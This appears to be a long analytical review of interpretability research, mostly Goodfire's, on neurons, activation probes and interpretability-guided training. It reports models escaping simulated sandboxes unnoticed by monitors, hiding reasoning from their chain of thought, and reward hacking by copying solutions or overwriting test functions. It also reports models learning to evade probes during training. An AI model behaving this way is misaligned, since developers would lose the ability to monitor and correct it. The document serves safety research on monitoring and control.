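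*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, relays the views of three critics reported by MIT Technology Review, which also interviewed Cammarata. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it left the underlying problems just as difficult. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, and thought the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

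Potts's first point was fair in October, because Cammarata had labelled the essay a working hypothesis and much of it consists of examples. The point is less fair after the November studies, which tested neurons by intervening on them and came partly from outside Goodfire. Potts's second point, that the hard problems are as hard as before, is still a good one.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata counts the poles for which an auditor can name one main job. Hilton estimates how much of the model's working anyone understands. There is no agreed unit for that, so the number is best taken as a judgement that the share is tiny. Both could be right, because someone could know the main job of most poles without understanding how they together produce the model's behaviour.

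A list of neuron descriptions covers only part of a model, because it leaves out the attention heads. The neurons also share the residual stream, and in Llama 3.3 70B about 2.3 million of them write to the same 8,192 numbers. Their output vectors cannot all be at right angles, so some of what they write must overlap, however interpretable each neuron is. Cammarata's evidence is about the neurons, and superposition could still be common in the residual stream.

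Cammarata acknowledged in the interview that combinations of neurons are another open question. A model might represent something through modest activity in many neurons, none of which would reveal it alone. Someone who read the neurons one at a time could describe each accurately without noticing, for example, that together they represent the days of the week as a circle. Shone and Dunlap's results on facts are mildly encouraging, since the many neurons behind a fact were at least on related subjects.

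Cammarata also conceded that some readers had taken the claims too far and that the findings were neither unlimited good news nor a full solution. This is much more modest than the essay's title and fairly close to Nanda's position. Nanda's team had given up on ambitious reverse engineering the year before, and the two now disagree mainly about whether better access to neurons is a reason to resume it.

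A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text might also fail on text that nobody has tested, such as a carefully constructed attack. This matters because, as testingthewaters points out in a reply to Goodfire's work, the field set out to explain, and if possible predict, harmful behaviour in situations unlike the training data. Suppose a neuron has a second function that appears once in 100 billion tokens. A search through 10 billion tokens would have about a 90% chance of missing it, but a popular model could still process such text regularly.

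Agents can look for a neuron's hidden functions by experiment as well as by searching. They have made a start by writing text to activate neurons beyond the natural range, but they based that text on descriptions they already had. To find an unsuspected function, they would need to search for inputs that activate the neuron but don't fit its description.

### Using neurons without training a tool

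A customer may care more about whether neurons are useful than about these questions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on several safety tasks. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and the words their outputs promoted. Neither method required training a classifier or labeling examples.

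The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind's researchers got much the same result from SAEs, so developers have little reason to replace a trained classifier for a known type of harm. Neurons would be more useful for a new type of harm, before anyone had collected examples of it.

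Neurons worked better for steering. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models by further training. Since every neuron in the altered model has a counterpart in the original, Shone and Dunlap could compare the two models neuron by neuron and see where the new behaviour had come from. SAEs trained separately on the two models would have no such natural pairing.

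The same comparison exposed a weakness in "unlearning", which means training a model to lose dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget material useful for cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, in a way that resembled a backdoor. A developer who tested such a model only by asking it questions could conclude that the knowledge was gone.

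## Monitoring a model by reading its activations

When developers already know what kind of harm to look for, a classifier trained on labelled examples usually detects it better than a few SAE features or neurons do. The simplest such classifier for activations is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio introduced, according to *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025). Probes are older and simpler than Goodfire's other methods, but they have produced some of its most directly useful results.

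### From labelled examples to a score

Suppose a developer wants to detect requests for help with fraud. A researcher collects example texts, labels each one 1 (fraud) or 0 (harmless), runs the model on them and saves the activations h at one layer. The probe has one weight for each activation, plus a single extra number b:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sum w · h + b can be any number, and the sigmoid squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as an estimated probability of fraud. Training adjusts w and b to minimise

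L = −Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

where y is the label and the sum runs over the examples. Confident mistakes add most to this total. The model's own weights don't change.

In a toy model with two activations, training might produce w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. A text with activations (2, −1) gets a sum of 1.5 and a score of 0.82, and a text with activations (0, 1) gets a sum of −0.5 and a score of 0.38. The developer chooses the score at which the probe raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also flags more innocent users.

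The probe scores every token, so a developer needs a rule for combining the scores into a verdict on the whole conversation. Taking the highest score is simple, but it makes false alarms more likely in long sessions. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, a harmless session of 100,000 tokens would trigger one about 10% of the time.

Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model has already computed. A probe on the residual stream of Llama 3.3 70B needs 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, which adds roughly one part in 8.5 million to the 140 billion operations the model performs for each token. Having a second model of the same size read everything would about double the computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports similar savings, about a millionfold, for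 probes that look for conversations that might lead to significant harm. The probes were trained on artificial examples and performed about as well as medium-sized language-model monitors on varied real-world data.

A language model is still more convenient for most classification jobs, because it takes instructions in English and needs no labelled data. Probes make more sense when there is too much text for a second model to read, or when examples convey what the developer wants better than a written instruction would. They are also useful when developers have reason to doubt what the model writes about itself.

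### Models that write down less of their reasoning

That doubt has grown during 2026. Developers commonly use one language model to monitor another by checking its actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that this is getting harder. Its paper *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

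One of these properties is that models have needed to write out their working to solve hard problems. AISI's researchers measured this with mathematics questions, rating each by how long it would take a strong student competitor. Without written working, earlier models could solve problems rated at up to about 6 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, but they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The test gives little evidence of how often models do this without being told.

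Watching only a model's actions has become less reliable too. AISI told models to break out of simulated restricted environments while a monitor checked what they did but not what they wrote. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reports. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught almost all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

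*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that models reason better without writing when their initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning shows. Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but conclude that models' written reasoning will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up. If they are right, the problem will be difficult to train away, because developers are paying for better text prediction, which is one of its causes.

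A model can also keep writing out its reasoning after it has settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater* (March 2026), Goodfire researchers and colleagues trained probes to read a model's final answer from its activations while it was still reasoning. On easy questions, the probes could often read the answer long before a monitor reading the text could, which means much of the later reasoning was for show. On hard questions, the answer took longer to appear in the activations. When the model wrote that it was changing its mind, the probe readings usually changed sharply too, which suggests that the text still carried real information.

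A model that reasons without writing must do so in its activations, and probes can look for that reasoning there. Probes can still depend on written text, though, because they learn from labeled examples, and people or language models often label these by reading what the model wrote. The less a model writes, the harder it is to produce good labels.

### Detecting reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high training or test score in a way the designers did not intend, such as finding the answer key. It is a good test for probes because a successful hack can look exactly like a correct solution. In Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues studied three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for AI agents. They found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and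 benchmark.

Those rates are startling, but the category is broad. It includes models that copied a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem themselves, which is plainly cheating. It also seems to include models that recognised they were being evaluated or reasoned about hidden tests. Neither is cheating in itself, so the figures are better evidence that models consider how they are being scored than that they cheat most of the time.

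To find an internal signal for this behaviour, the researchers used simple artificial examples of code and a method called difference in means. They averaged the activations over the examples with reward hacking, averaged them over the examples without it, and subtracted:

w = mean(h, hacking) − mean(h, honest)

For example, if the two averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0), and the second activation would be ignored. Unlike the training described above, this method doesn't adjust weights repeatedly. It is also less likely to fit chance patterns in a small dataset, though w will include any consistent difference between the two groups, even one unrelated to cheating.

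Bergen and colleagues checked for this by searching internet text for passages that strongly activated the direction. One described manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another described a network that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, and had hidden the information it needed in a nearly invisible signal. Neither passage resembles the artificial code, so the direction evidently responds to something more general than a coding style.

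But both passages are about cheating, and nobody was cheating while writing them. A direction that responds to the topic could also respond when a model notices an unprotected answer key and decides not to use it. Goodfire's title says that models "know" when they are reward hacking, but the passages show only that a concept related to cheating is active. That concept is often active when a model is reward hacking, but the more often it is active at other times, the more false alarms the probe will raise.

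Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that language models reading the chain of thought missed, and that the probes worked well beyond their training data. The first result matters most to a buyer who already has a chain-of-thought monitor, but it depends on who decides whether a run was a hack. Any two imperfect monitors will each catch some cases that the other misses, and a monitor can catch more by raising more alarms, so a fair comparison has to hold the number of false alarms equal.

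The argument from scale is easier to accept. Goodfire notes that Anthropic recently had to search 481 million transcripts while investigating security incidents. At 2,000 tokens each, which is short for an agent, the transcripts would total almost a trillion tokens. Human reviewers could not read that much, and using a language model to read it would be very expensive.

Goodfire suggests using the probes during training to pause runs in which a model is cheating and to identify broken or impossible tasks that encourage cheating. A probe can help engineers find broken tasks even if many of its individual flags are wrong. If it flags 80% of attempts at one task and 5% at the others, an engineer has a good reason to look at that task. Feeding a probe's score back to the model as a training reward is riskier than either of these uses.

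### When almost every session is innocent

Hacking in the ordinary sense, breaking into other people's computers, is much rarer. In October 2026, Goodfire reported that its monitors for Kimi K3 caught 93% of malicious hacking sessions. It put the cost at about $185 per million exchanges, compared with about $200,000 for the alternative, which is presumably having a large language model check every exchange. The larger figure is 20 cents per exchange, enough to have a model priced at $5 per million tokens read 40,000 tokens.

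The saving is about a thousandfold. The detection rate is harder to judge, because its value depends on how often the monitor flags innocent sessions and on how many of those there are. Suppose that 1 session in 10,000 is malicious and that the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million sessions, 100 are malicious and the monitor catches 93 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999 sessions. The share of alerts that are correct is

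93 / (93 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

A reviewer would have to go through about 108 alerts to find one real attacker. If bad sessions were common, a much larger share of the same monitor's alerts would be correct.

| Share of sessions that are bad | Caught, per million sessions | False alarms, per million sessions | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 465,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,300 | 9,900 | 48.4% |
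| 1 in 10,000 | 93 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The rate in the first row is close to the lowest that Goodfire found for reward hacking in open models. Probes may therefore be more immediately useful to a developer monitoring its own training runs than to one monitoring public use. If 1 in 10,000 sessions is harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009% for half the alerts to be correct. To measure a rate that low, a developer needs many tens of thousands of sessions that it knows to be harmless.

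Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer but harder to monitor. If the models themselves do behave dangerously less often, a smaller share of a probe's alerts about such behaviour will be correct, even if the probe is as accurate as before.

The probe is still useful because a developer can follow it with a slower and better check. If the probe flags 1% of a million exchanges and a large language model reads only those, the total cost is about $2,185 ($185 for the probe and $2,000 for the model), roughly a ninetieth of the $200,000 it would cost for the model to read them all. In the example with 100 malicious sessions, suppose the second check recognises 95% of the real attacks it sees and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. That leaves 88 correct alerts and 100 wrong ones, which a small team could review. This assumes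 that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, but the same innocent material, such as a security researcher's legitimate work, might well trigger both. The second check also cannot catch the seven attacks that the probe missed.

The acceptable error rate also depends on what happens after an alert. A rate that is tolerable when an alert prompts a second look would be unacceptable if each alert closed somebody's account.

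### Personal data at Rakuten

Goodfire's best-documented commercial use of probes is more modest. Rakuten wanted to find and remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages to its AI agents before processing the messages further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a detector that had to be inexpensive enough to run on every message and had to miss very little. For privacy reasons, Goodfire had to train it on artificial messages, and it then had to work on real ones that Goodfire had never seen.

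The detector reads the activations of a "sidecar", a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B that processes the same message as the model that answers the customer. Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 features on the sidecar's layer 12, then trained a classifier to use the active features to decide whether each token belonged to one of the four kinds of personal data. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, so it was not a linear probe.

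Because of the sidecar, the detector also lacks the main economic advantage of probes, that the model is already running. It was still 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, which did the job about equally well. The detector can only classify the text of the message and gives no information about what the main model is computing, so a detector built this way could not check that model's unwritten reasoning.

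Goodfire also gave the job to Llama 3.1 8B directly, by asking it in words to find the personal data. The comparison uses the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of alerts that are correct and R is the share of real cases caught. The model scored 51% when asked and 96% when Goodfire used the SAE probe on its activations. The information was evidently present in the activations, and the prompt failed to get it out. But the probe had learned from labelled examples and the prompted model had not, so some of the gap simply reflects training.

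A fairer comparison was with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned on the same task. It matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal data, and beat it when finding at least half of the piece was enough. Goodfire acknowledges this and says that probes shouldn't be used in some contexts. But it argues that probes let a customer add a detector for something new without retraining the existing ones or running another model. That would help a company with dozens of rules to enforce much more than a company with one.

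More surprisingly, the SAE probes beat probes on the raw activations, especially on real messages. Smith and colleagues had found the opposite for harmful requests. Goodfire suggests several reasons, including a larger difference between training and real data, an SAE with fewer features relative to the size of the activations, and the Japanese text, which Llama 3.1 8B has little support for. The SAE probes had no advantage on English text alone. However, they held up better when Goodfire deliberately corrupted some of the training labels.

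*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* also found that SAE probes beat raw-activation probes when the SAE probes used each feature's highest value across the text. Raw-activation probes improved considerably when researchers added a prompt about the task before reading the activations, especially when training data was scarce or differed from the test data. Neither kind of probe has consistently performed better, so a developer has to test both on its own data.

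### Whether a probe explains anything

Rakuten can use its detector without knowing how Llama recognises a phone number, and the same is true of most probes. Training finds weights that separate the labelled examples using any cue that helps, even one that only happened to accompany the property in the training data. For instance, question marks appeared only in Smith and colleagues' harmless examples, so a probe that relied on them could have raised a false alarm when somebody asked for a recipe without a question mark.

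A probe may detect the right property without finding the part of the model that uses it to produce behaviour. *Probing is not enough*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers regularly prove that a probe detects a property but seldom test whether what it found affects behaviour. It cites a study by Nguyen and colleagues of whether models recognise that they are being evaluated. Their probe would rank a random positive example above a random negative one about 83% of the time, but when they steered the model along the direction the probe had found, they recovered less than 5% of the behaviour.

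A monitor may work even if the signal it reads doesn't cause the behaviour, just as a smoke detector works although smoke doesn't cause fire. But a signal that only accompanies a behaviour can stop doing so after further training, and without an explanation for the link, the developer can't predict when. Finding a direction in the activations that causes the behaviour would give some reason to expect the link to last.

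*Making linear probes interpretable* offers a partial remedy by training the probe on SAE features with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. The remaining weights show which features the probe relies on, so a researcher can remove an irrelevant feature or correct the training data. Goodfire cites the same advantage for Rakuten's detector. This explanation of the probe is only as good as the feature labels, and it doesn't show how the model computed the features or whether later parts of the network use them.

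By the standard in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which Goodfire's McGrath co-wrote, a probe alone is therefore not a mechanistic explanation. It identifies information in the activations but doesn't show which parts of the model produced it. Researchers can follow up on a probe by steering along its direction, ablating the neurons that write to it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as they predict. A customer who only wants alerts has little reason to pay for those experiments until the alerts become unreliable.

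## Using knowledge of a model's internals to train it

The methods described so far examine or adjust a model after training. Goodfire wants to use them during training to control what a model learns from its data, an approach it calls intentional design. The fullest statement of the idea is Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay Tom McGrath published in February 2026.

McGrath describes current training as guess-and-check. Developers train a model, test it, change the data in ways they hope will help, and train it again. They can't adjust the training in the middle of a run, and the model learns every pattern in the data, including many that nobody meant to teach.

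McGrath's example is a text that does basic arithmetic in the style of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses backpropagation, the calculation that works backwards through a network to find how each weight and activation affects the error. This gives a gradient g for the residual stream at each token. If an SAE feature j has direction dⱼ and activity hⱼ, its share of the lesson is

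sⱼ = average over tokens of hⱼ (dⱼ · g)

A value far from zero means training on this text would strongly affect that feature. For the pirate text, the affected features included arithmetic and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So". In principle, a developer could write "stop talking like a pirate", and software could find the features with matching labels and exclude them from the training.

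McGrath says that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't stop a model from learning pirate talk, because training on the same data still rewards it and the model learns another way to produce it. Goodfire calls this fighting backprop, which is where *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with McGrath and Dan Balsam, gets its title. The alternative is to change the training so that it no longer rewards the unwanted behavior.

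*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. In the pirate example, an engineer could steer the model towards pirate speech during training. Because the steering already produces pirate speech, training does little to teach it, and the model stops talking like a pirate when the engineer removes the steering. Prompting the model to talk like a pirate during training, then dropping the prompt, should work in much the same way.

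McGrath acknowledges that developers could solve the pirate problem by writing better examples, and that current techniques work only for fairly simple behaviours. Features may also change meaning as a model learns, so the tools used to guide training could go out of date before it ends.

### A hallucination detector as the reward

Goodfire's main demonstration of intentional design uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can easily score mathematics or code, but a long answer about history may contain dozens of factual claims, and a person or another model with a search engine has to check each one.

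Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to do most of this checking for Google's Gemma 3 12B. Gemma first answered about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, picked out the checkable claims and searched the web to label each one as supported or not. The researchers then trained one probe to locate claims in Gemma's activations and another to estimate whether a claim was false.

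Suppose Gemma writes that Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize in 1905, when the correct year is 1903. If the second probe flags the date, Gemma receives the claim in a separate conversation and chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct it. It then writes a short passage carrying out that choice, such as a statement that it isn't sure of the date.

Two further probes, also trained on Gemini's labels, score these passages. One estimates whether a retraction properly withdraws the false claim, and the other whether a correction puts a true one in its place. The reward is

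reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

where an unmodified copy of Gemma judges the first two. A clear, relevant correction with a probe score of 0.8 gets the full 0.8, whereas gibberish gets almost nothing however highly the probe rates it. Because retracting is easier than correcting, the researchers adjusted the rewards to keep corrections at about 60% of the total. Training then updated Gemma's weights over 360 steps.

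The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes text written by the model being trained. They never read that model's own activations, so it can change its score only by changing what it writes.

Hallucinations fell by 58%, but only with the probes running alongside the trained model and choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Of the 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims and 13 from the corrections themselves. The other 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate. A customer who took only the new weights would get the 10% reduction. The original Gemma, with the same probes and inserted corrections but no training, hallucinated roughly 31% less.

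A model can also reduce its errors by saying less. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 for the original, so saying less does not explain the 10% reduction in errors. With corrections inserted, it made 59.1. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons, which suggests that training did not change their general quality. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by a point or less, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

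The monitor still caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims, and the model mishandled 42% of those. Gemini judged the results using much the same prompts and tools that had produced the probes' training labels, so any mistake it made consistently would have gone unnoticed in both the labels and the evaluation. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

The probes' main advantage was their cost. Computing rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, whereas having Gemini check everything with web search would have cost an estimated $344,064, or 90 times as much. The smaller figure excludes the Gemini labels used to train the probes, and a developer would have to pay for new labels for each new behaviour. A cheaper judge would also narrow the gap. The researchers tried the cheapest one available by asking Gemma to grade its own corrections from 1 to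 10, but the probes did nearly 15 percentage points better than these grades at choosing the best of 256 attempts. At Rakuten, too, probes reading a model's activations did better than asking the model directly.

### Reading a dataset before training on it

The hallucination project started with a known fault. Bhalla and colleagues looked for unknown ones by examining Dolci, a collection of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 used to train its Olmo models. Each pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like the chosen ones.

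Olmo suited this work because Ai2 publishes the individual pairs, the training recipes and copies of the model from intermediate stages. Goodfire could therefore change one part of the training, run it again and compare the result with Ai2's own model. Leon Bergen, one of the lead researchers, said this meant they didn't have to guess which stage had caused an effect.

The researchers ran the responses through Llama 3.1 8B and used an SAE to record which features were active, then grouped features that tended to occur together. For each group, they measured how much more often its features were active in the chosen response than in the rejected one, and called this u. Finally, they compared similar training examples with the rest of the dataset:

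Δ = average u inside the cluster − average u outside it

For instance, if features for refusing had an average u of −0.30 among requests for crime fiction and 0.05 elsewhere, Δ would be −0.35, a prediction that training will make the model refuse such requests less often. Subtracting the average elsewhere matters because chosen responses tend to be longer, which makes many features look as if the data favour them.

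Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model and measured what had changed. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed (R² = 0.9). They accounted for 58% for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt, partly because some clusters made up only about 0.1% of the data. These are good results for a forecast made before training. However, the researchers used the same SAE to make the forecast and measure the outcome, and took the test prompts from Dolci, so any behaviour the SAE had no feature for would be missing from both.

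Standard safety benchmarks confirmed the most important prediction, that training on Dolci would make models more willing to answer harmful requests. The researchers traced this partly to pairs in which the prompt presented a harmful request as fiction and the chosen response complied. They also found a cluster that nobody would have thought to write a test for, fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the chosen responses described the scene in vivid detail while the rejected ones politely declined, and the trained model readily fulfilled such requests.

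### From a diagnosis to a repair

The repair that worked best for safety was to change the reward. In theory, this kind of training gives each response y a new probability

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

where r is the reward and β limits how far the model can move. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, one earns a reward of 2 because it contains emoji and the other earns 1, and β is 1. After training, the model will write the emoji answer e times, or about 2.7 times, as often. If a feature or probe gives a score s for emoji, the developer can replace the reward with r − λs. With s = 1 for the emoji answer, s = 0 for the other and λ = 1, both answers earn 1 and remain equally likely.

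Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also making the models refuse harmless ones. It also kept much of the general improvement from preference training. The theory assumes that concepts are independent, but they often aren't. When the researchers targeted one formatting habit, such as bold text, other formatting habits usually declined too.

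Goodfire has so far been considerably better at forecasting unwanted behaviours than at repairing them. Its researchers had less success with behaviours confined to particular prompts. After training on Dolci, the model praised users for nonsensical physics theories and gave invented web links on sensitive topics. The repairs partly reduced both behaviours, but the improvement was statistically reliable only for the links. The model also became more willing to write fan fiction even after the researchers filtered it out, perhaps because an earlier stage of training had included a larger batch of the same material.

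Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from earlier in 2026, gives clearer numbers on tracing a fault to individual examples. It studied an older Ai2 model, OLMo 2 7B, which refused to write a message spreading lies about a competitor but agreed when the request added "no more than 50 words". Preference training had introduced this weakness. The researchers represented the change in behaviour, and the lesson in each training pair, as differences between activations:

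b = average of [h(new answer) − h(old answer)]
d = h(chosen) − h(rejected)

They then ranked the 378,000 pairs by the cosine similarity between d and b. In most of the top pairs, the request was crude or explicit, and the chosen response fulfilled it while the rejected one declined.

Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and retraining reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs reduced them by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics performance. The biggest reduction, 84%, came from removing all the data written by the four language models that the ranking identified as the worst of the 20 that had produced the dataset. The ranking cost about $30 to run once the researchers had built the probe, compared with $500 for a language-model judge and $320 for a method based on gradients, although both alternatives did better when the researchers removed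 only a small number of pairs.

Goodfire can score every training example, but no single example caused the fault. Removing all 30,000 pairs, which made up 8% of the dataset, still left more than a third of the harmful responses.

### Exaggerating what training changed

A developer also needs to find rare behaviours that the forecast missed. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published in August 2025, makes them more common by exaggerating the difference between a model before and after training. It works on logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities:

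logits_amplified = logits_after + α (logits_after − logits_before)

Suppose a model must either refuse or comply. Before training, the logit for complying is 9 below the logit for refusing, so the model complies about once in 8,100 responses. After training, the gap is 7, and the model complies about once in 1,100 responses. With α = 1, the formula extends the change by another 2, narrowing the gap to 5, so the amplified model complies about once in 150 responses. The program uses the amplified logits to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

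Goodfire tested amplification on a small Llama model trained on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked about an unhappy marriage, the model gave a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts without amplification and once in 30 with it. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer, a tester would need about 90 samples instead of 30,000.

The method can also give early warning that training is making a model more likely to comply with a hostile request. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model refused the same hostile request in all 50,000 attempts, both before a stage of reinforcement learning and 5% of the way through it. By the end of that stage, it complied once in 100 attempts. The amplified version already complied once in 25 attempts at the 5% point.

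Goodfire points out that the amplified rate can't be used to estimate how common a behaviour will be, since it was higher than the rate the finished model reached. Amplification might also exaggerate a small change that would never have become a real problem, so testers have to confirm whatever they find. Unlike the other methods in this section, amplification needs only the two models' output scores, and it doesn't explain the behaviour.

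### Whether training ruins the detector

Using interpretability in training has a possible cost. Some researchers hope to keep interpretability tools as a final check on finished models, much as teachers keep an exam separate from the practice questions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against such tools "The Most Forbidden Technique", as Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, recall. The objection has three premises:

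1. Training encourages whatever improves the detector's score.
2. A model can improve that score while keeping the unwanted behaviour.
3. A good score then stops being independent evidence that the behaviour has gone.

The first premise does little more than describe training, and Goodfire doesn't dispute it. McGrath also accepts that the other two hold for the crudest method, which sends gradients straight through a probe into the model. Goodfire replies that better methods avoid the problem, and its main evidence is the hallucination project.

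That project bears on the second premise because Gemini, and not only the probes, detected fewer false claims after training. The model had therefore improved its score at least partly by doing what the researchers wanted. The project also bears on the third premise, because when the researchers ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations instead of the frozen copy's, the probes selected corrections about as well as before. This comparison covered a single training run, and Prasad and colleagues say that further training might still teach a model to evade the probes.

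*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) gives stronger support to the objection's second premise. Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model overwrite the function that tested its answers. They penalised the model whenever a probe or a language-model judge detected this. In most of the ten runs with each monitor, the model learned to cheat anyway.

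The probe failed in two stages. First, the model wrote cheating code that the probe would have missed even on the original model's activations. Later, after cheating had become common, the model's own activations shifted so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. Goodfire's best-known safeguard is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which training can't alter. This would prevent only the second kind of evasion.

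Wong and colleagues also tested artificial monitors that had access to the right answer but made random mistakes. Monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real ones of the same or higher accuracy, since random mistakes have no pattern to exploit. A monitor's accuracy before training was therefore a poor guide to how well it would work during training. Changing the probe's design may not prevent evasion either. Wehner and Fritz cite work by Gupta and Jenner in which attention-based probes resisted evasion, but the probe that failed here was also attention-based.

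The two projects may have had different results because of what else each model was rewarded for. Qwen earned most of its points by passing tests, and cheating was an easy way to pass, so the penalty worked against the rest of the reward. Goodfire's reward gave Gemma no points for keeping a false claim. This explanation fits the advice not to fight backprop, as does Wong and colleagues' finding that cheating declined when they included easier problems, which the model could solve honestly. But commercial developers will often face the same conflict as the Qwen project, because users like confident and detailed answers. Wong and colleagues built a closer equivalent to the commercial case, in which a model earned points for the number of facts in a biography and could invent them. In that task and a medical one, some of their improved monitors brought the unwanted behaviour back to its level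 before training.

Their most worrying result for the third premise came from a probe trained on examples of this kind of cheating. The probe suppressed the cheating in new runs, but the model's activations still shifted about as much as they had under the ordinary probe. A developer could see a well-behaved model and not realise that the detector had become less reliable.

Wehner and Fritz found less damage. They trained Gemma 3 1B to give fewer toxic replies to toxic comments, using preference pairs chosen by either a probe or an ordinary text classifier. They then tested probes that had not been used in the training, as well as new probes trained on the finished model. The last two columns give the chance that a probe scores a random toxic reply above a random harmless one.

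| What chose the preferred reply | Toxic replies (23% before training) | Held-out probes | Newly trained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Detection held up better after training with probes than with the classifier, which counts against the third premise. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model has to preserve the difference between toxic and harmless replies to learn how a probe ranks them. A simpler explanation is that all the replies came from the original model, so training never tested new ones that might have fooled the probe. The experiment also used a small model and a single training run, and with only 100 test prompts, the classifier's lead over the single probe amounts to three replies.

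Steering directions can also become less effective. When Bhalla and colleagues steered models during training to strengthen refusals, the same direction had less effect on the finished models, and recalculating it only partly solved the problem. The direction kept more of its effect when they steered to remove the reward for the unwanted lesson. This is evidence for both the third premise and Goodfire's claim that the choice of method matters.

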